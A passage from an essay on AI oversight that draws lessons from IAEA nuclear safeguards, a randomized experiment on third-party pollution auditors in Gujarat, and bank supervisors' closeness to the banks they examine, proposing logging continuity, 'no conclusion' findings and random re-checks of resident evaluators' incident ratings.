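Remote equipment is also useful only while the country leaves it in place. North Korea expelled the agency's inspectors in 2009, and outsiders now depend on satellite images, airborne particles and seismic data. Georgia Tech explains that once someone breaks the seals or removes the cameras, inspectors lose the "continuity of knowledge", an unbroken chain of verification. Inspectors can't find out what happened in the meantime by putting the cameras back.

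Likewise, if a customer turns off an AI system's logging for a month, a new engineer can't recover the missing transcripts by turning it back on. Before a developer withdraws its staff, it should make sure that logging will continue and that someone will receive an alert if it stops.

Some countries still have an old form of agreement with the IAEA, meant for states with very little nuclear material, that limits what the agency can verify. In a 2025 report, the IAEA said it can no longer draw a safeguards conclusion for these countries. An AI evaluator who saw too few records could likewise publish "no conclusion", which readers are less likely to mistake for a clean result than "we found no problems".

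Seals are harder to carry over to AI. Stealing nuclear material leaves less of it behind, but copying a model's weights leaves the original intact and takes no heavy equipment. Cryptographic fingerprints can show that weights or records have not changed, but they can't guarantee that a model will keep behaving the same way. Unlike nuclear material sealed in a container, a model with unchanged weights may handle a million requests a day, and it can behave quite differently after a customer gives it new instructions or tools.

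### Auditors who visited and still reported falsely

Visits don't help much if the inspector has a reason to hide the results. In the Indian state of Gujarat, heavily polluting factories must hire private auditors, who are supposed to visit for about a day in each of three seasons and measure the pollution. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a two-year experiment on this system with 473 factories. About half kept the usual arrangement, in which the factory chose and paid its auditor. The researchers changed four things for the others:

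- They assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- They paid the auditors from a central fund. The fee in the first year was 45,000 rupees, while factories under the usual arrangement reported paying about 24,000 on average.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20 per cent of the readings on unannounced visits.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings agreed with the repeated ones.

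Under the usual arrangement, 29 per cent of the readings falsely showed that a factory met the pollution limit. The new terms reduced that share by 23 percentage points. Some auditors worked under both sets of terms at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new ones, so hiring more honest people does not fully explain the improvement. The usual fee was often too low to cover the required measurements, which suggests that some auditors never took them.

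The factories also cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, with most of the reduction at the dirtiest plants. The researchers think the factories did this because they expected the regulator to receive more accurate reports. Gujarat's regulator could close a factory or cut off its electricity, while an outside evaluator of an AI company can usually only publish its findings. More honest audits might therefore change AI companies' behaviour less than they changed the factories'.

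Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes together, so they can't say how much each one contributed. They argue persuasively that the changes depend on one another. Higher pay would achieve little if nobody checked the auditors' readings, and even with checks, an auditor who hopes for more work from the same factory has a reason to be lenient. AI companies still choose the evaluators who work inside them, so checking the evaluators' work may not be enough to make their reports reliable.

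The repeated readings would be easier to arrange for AI. In Gujarat, the second team typically arrived ten days after the first, but a second AI evaluator could repeat a random fifth of the first one's tests remotely within hours. The developer would have to keep the tested version available, because an update between the two rounds could change the answers and make an honest evaluator look careless.

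### Inspectors who grow too close

Inspectors who work beside a company's staff may come to share their outlook. They may make friends, hope for a job there or start to see the company's problems as their own. Lim and colleagues quote a 2013 OCC report warning that examiners assigned to one bank for many years "may get stale and become too familiar" with its managers.

Both studies of office closures found that banks became less safe when their local office closed and more distant supervisors took over. For the banks studied, the benefits of having supervisors nearby seem to have outweighed the supervisors' loss of independence.

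But Lim and colleagues deliberately studied small banks, whose examiners travel from an office rather than work inside the bank. Their results are weak evidence about an examiner who has had a desk at the same large bank for ten years, or about an evaluator with permanent access to an AI company. They also cite research on banks where federal and state supervisors take turns. The state supervisors were more lenient, apparently because they cared more about the local economy.

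False reports were common in Gujarat even though its rules already required rotation, barring an audit firm from auditing the same factory for more than three years in a row. Rotation also has a drawback for AI oversight, because a new evaluator needs time to learn how a company's systems and records work, as the Hugging Face investigators did.

An AI company's resident evaluators could stay longer if someone else regularly checked their judgement. Suppose they rate 180 of the 200 incidents they review in a year as minor. A remote reviewer who has never met the company's staff could read the transcripts of 40 of those 180, chosen at random, without seeing the ratings. If the reviewer considered 10 of the 40 serious, the residents would have to explain the difference. They might know something about the system that makes those incidents harmless, or they might have begun to accept the company's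 excuses.
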